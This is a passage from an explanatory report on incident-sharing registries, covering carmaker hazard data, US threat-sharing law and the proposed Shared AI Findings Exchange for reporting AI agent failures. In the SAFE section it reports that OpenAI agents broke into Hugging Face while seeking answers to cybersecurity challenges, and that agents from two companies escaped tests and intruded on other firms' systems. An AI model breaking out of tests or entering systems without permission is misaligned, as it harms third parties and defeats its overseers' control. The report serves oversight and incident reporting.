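A registry can have different rules for reading and writing. Open reading and restricted writing suit ordinary software faults, because keeping them secret does little good and false entries are the main danger. For security flaws, it makes sense to let anyone report a flaw but at first show the details only to the people who can fix it.

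### Rewards and legal protection

Carmakers now have a commercial reason to share warnings. Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP partners with data firm to introduce live hazard warnings* describes a rule from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. From 2026, a manufacturer must share data on local hazards to score highly in the rating category that covers driver assistance. Euro NCAP recommends an exchange called Data for Road Safety, whose members include carmakers, service providers and road authorities. The exchange collects reports from vehicles and road operators and sends warnings to compatible vehicles through a cloud service. Manufacturers may use direct car-to-car messages instead.

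A good rating helps sell cars, so a carmaker can benefit from sharing even if other makers' customers receive most of the warnings. A software registry would need a similar reward, such as a discount from insurers or a requirement in large customers' contracts. Whoever offers the reward should tie it to accuracy, because a company rewarded for the number of warnings it shares would gain as much from a false warning as from a true one.

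Governments can instead make disclosure less risky for companies. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share threat intelligence under its rules. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later with a temporary extension. Companies therefore have to check that the protection is in force before relying on it.

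Legal protection didn't guarantee participation. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants in the government's automated exchange fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, a coalition of technology companies proposed a way to share reports of AI agents' failures. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to cybersecurity challenges they had been given. AIUC's founders said the attack involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Existing laws did not ensure a full investigation. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but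 EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Its backers belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. As Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* explains, members would have to report three kinds of incident:

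- An AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report some near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and the agent's permissions. A company would have to report an incident even if it had believed the agent was in a simulation. The table combines the deadlines given by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

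| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of aviation incidents and near misses. An Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, because that software can observe everything the agent does.

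The SAFE draft lacks an important part of the aviation system, its protection for people who file reports. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a technology vendor's newsletter, points out that NASA holds the reports, rather than the regulator that could punish those people. NASA removes names before adding reports to its database, and qualifying reporters are exempt from penalties. SAFE offers no such exemption and leaves regulators and affected parties their legal rights, so a company's careful records could be used against it in court.

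Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. That is weak evidence, because the companies most eager to join may have the least to disclose. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the SAFE alliance when it was announced, although agents from both companies had recently escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems.

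In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE is best treated as a proposal, not as evidence that companies will report their agents' failures.

SAFE's reports would also differ from entries in a hazard registry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. Companies, users and victims report these to institutions that are responsible for or oversee AI products. Agents write registry entries for one another, often about ordinary software faults. An agent about to write payment code needs a warning within seconds, so a preliminary report published after 30 days would be too late.

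SAFE and a registry could still support each other. SAFE's organisers hope to publish tests and detection rules that other organisations can reuse, and a registry could deliver these to agents when they need them. A sudden rise in registry entries about agents exceeding their permissions could also alert investigators to an incident that no company had reported.
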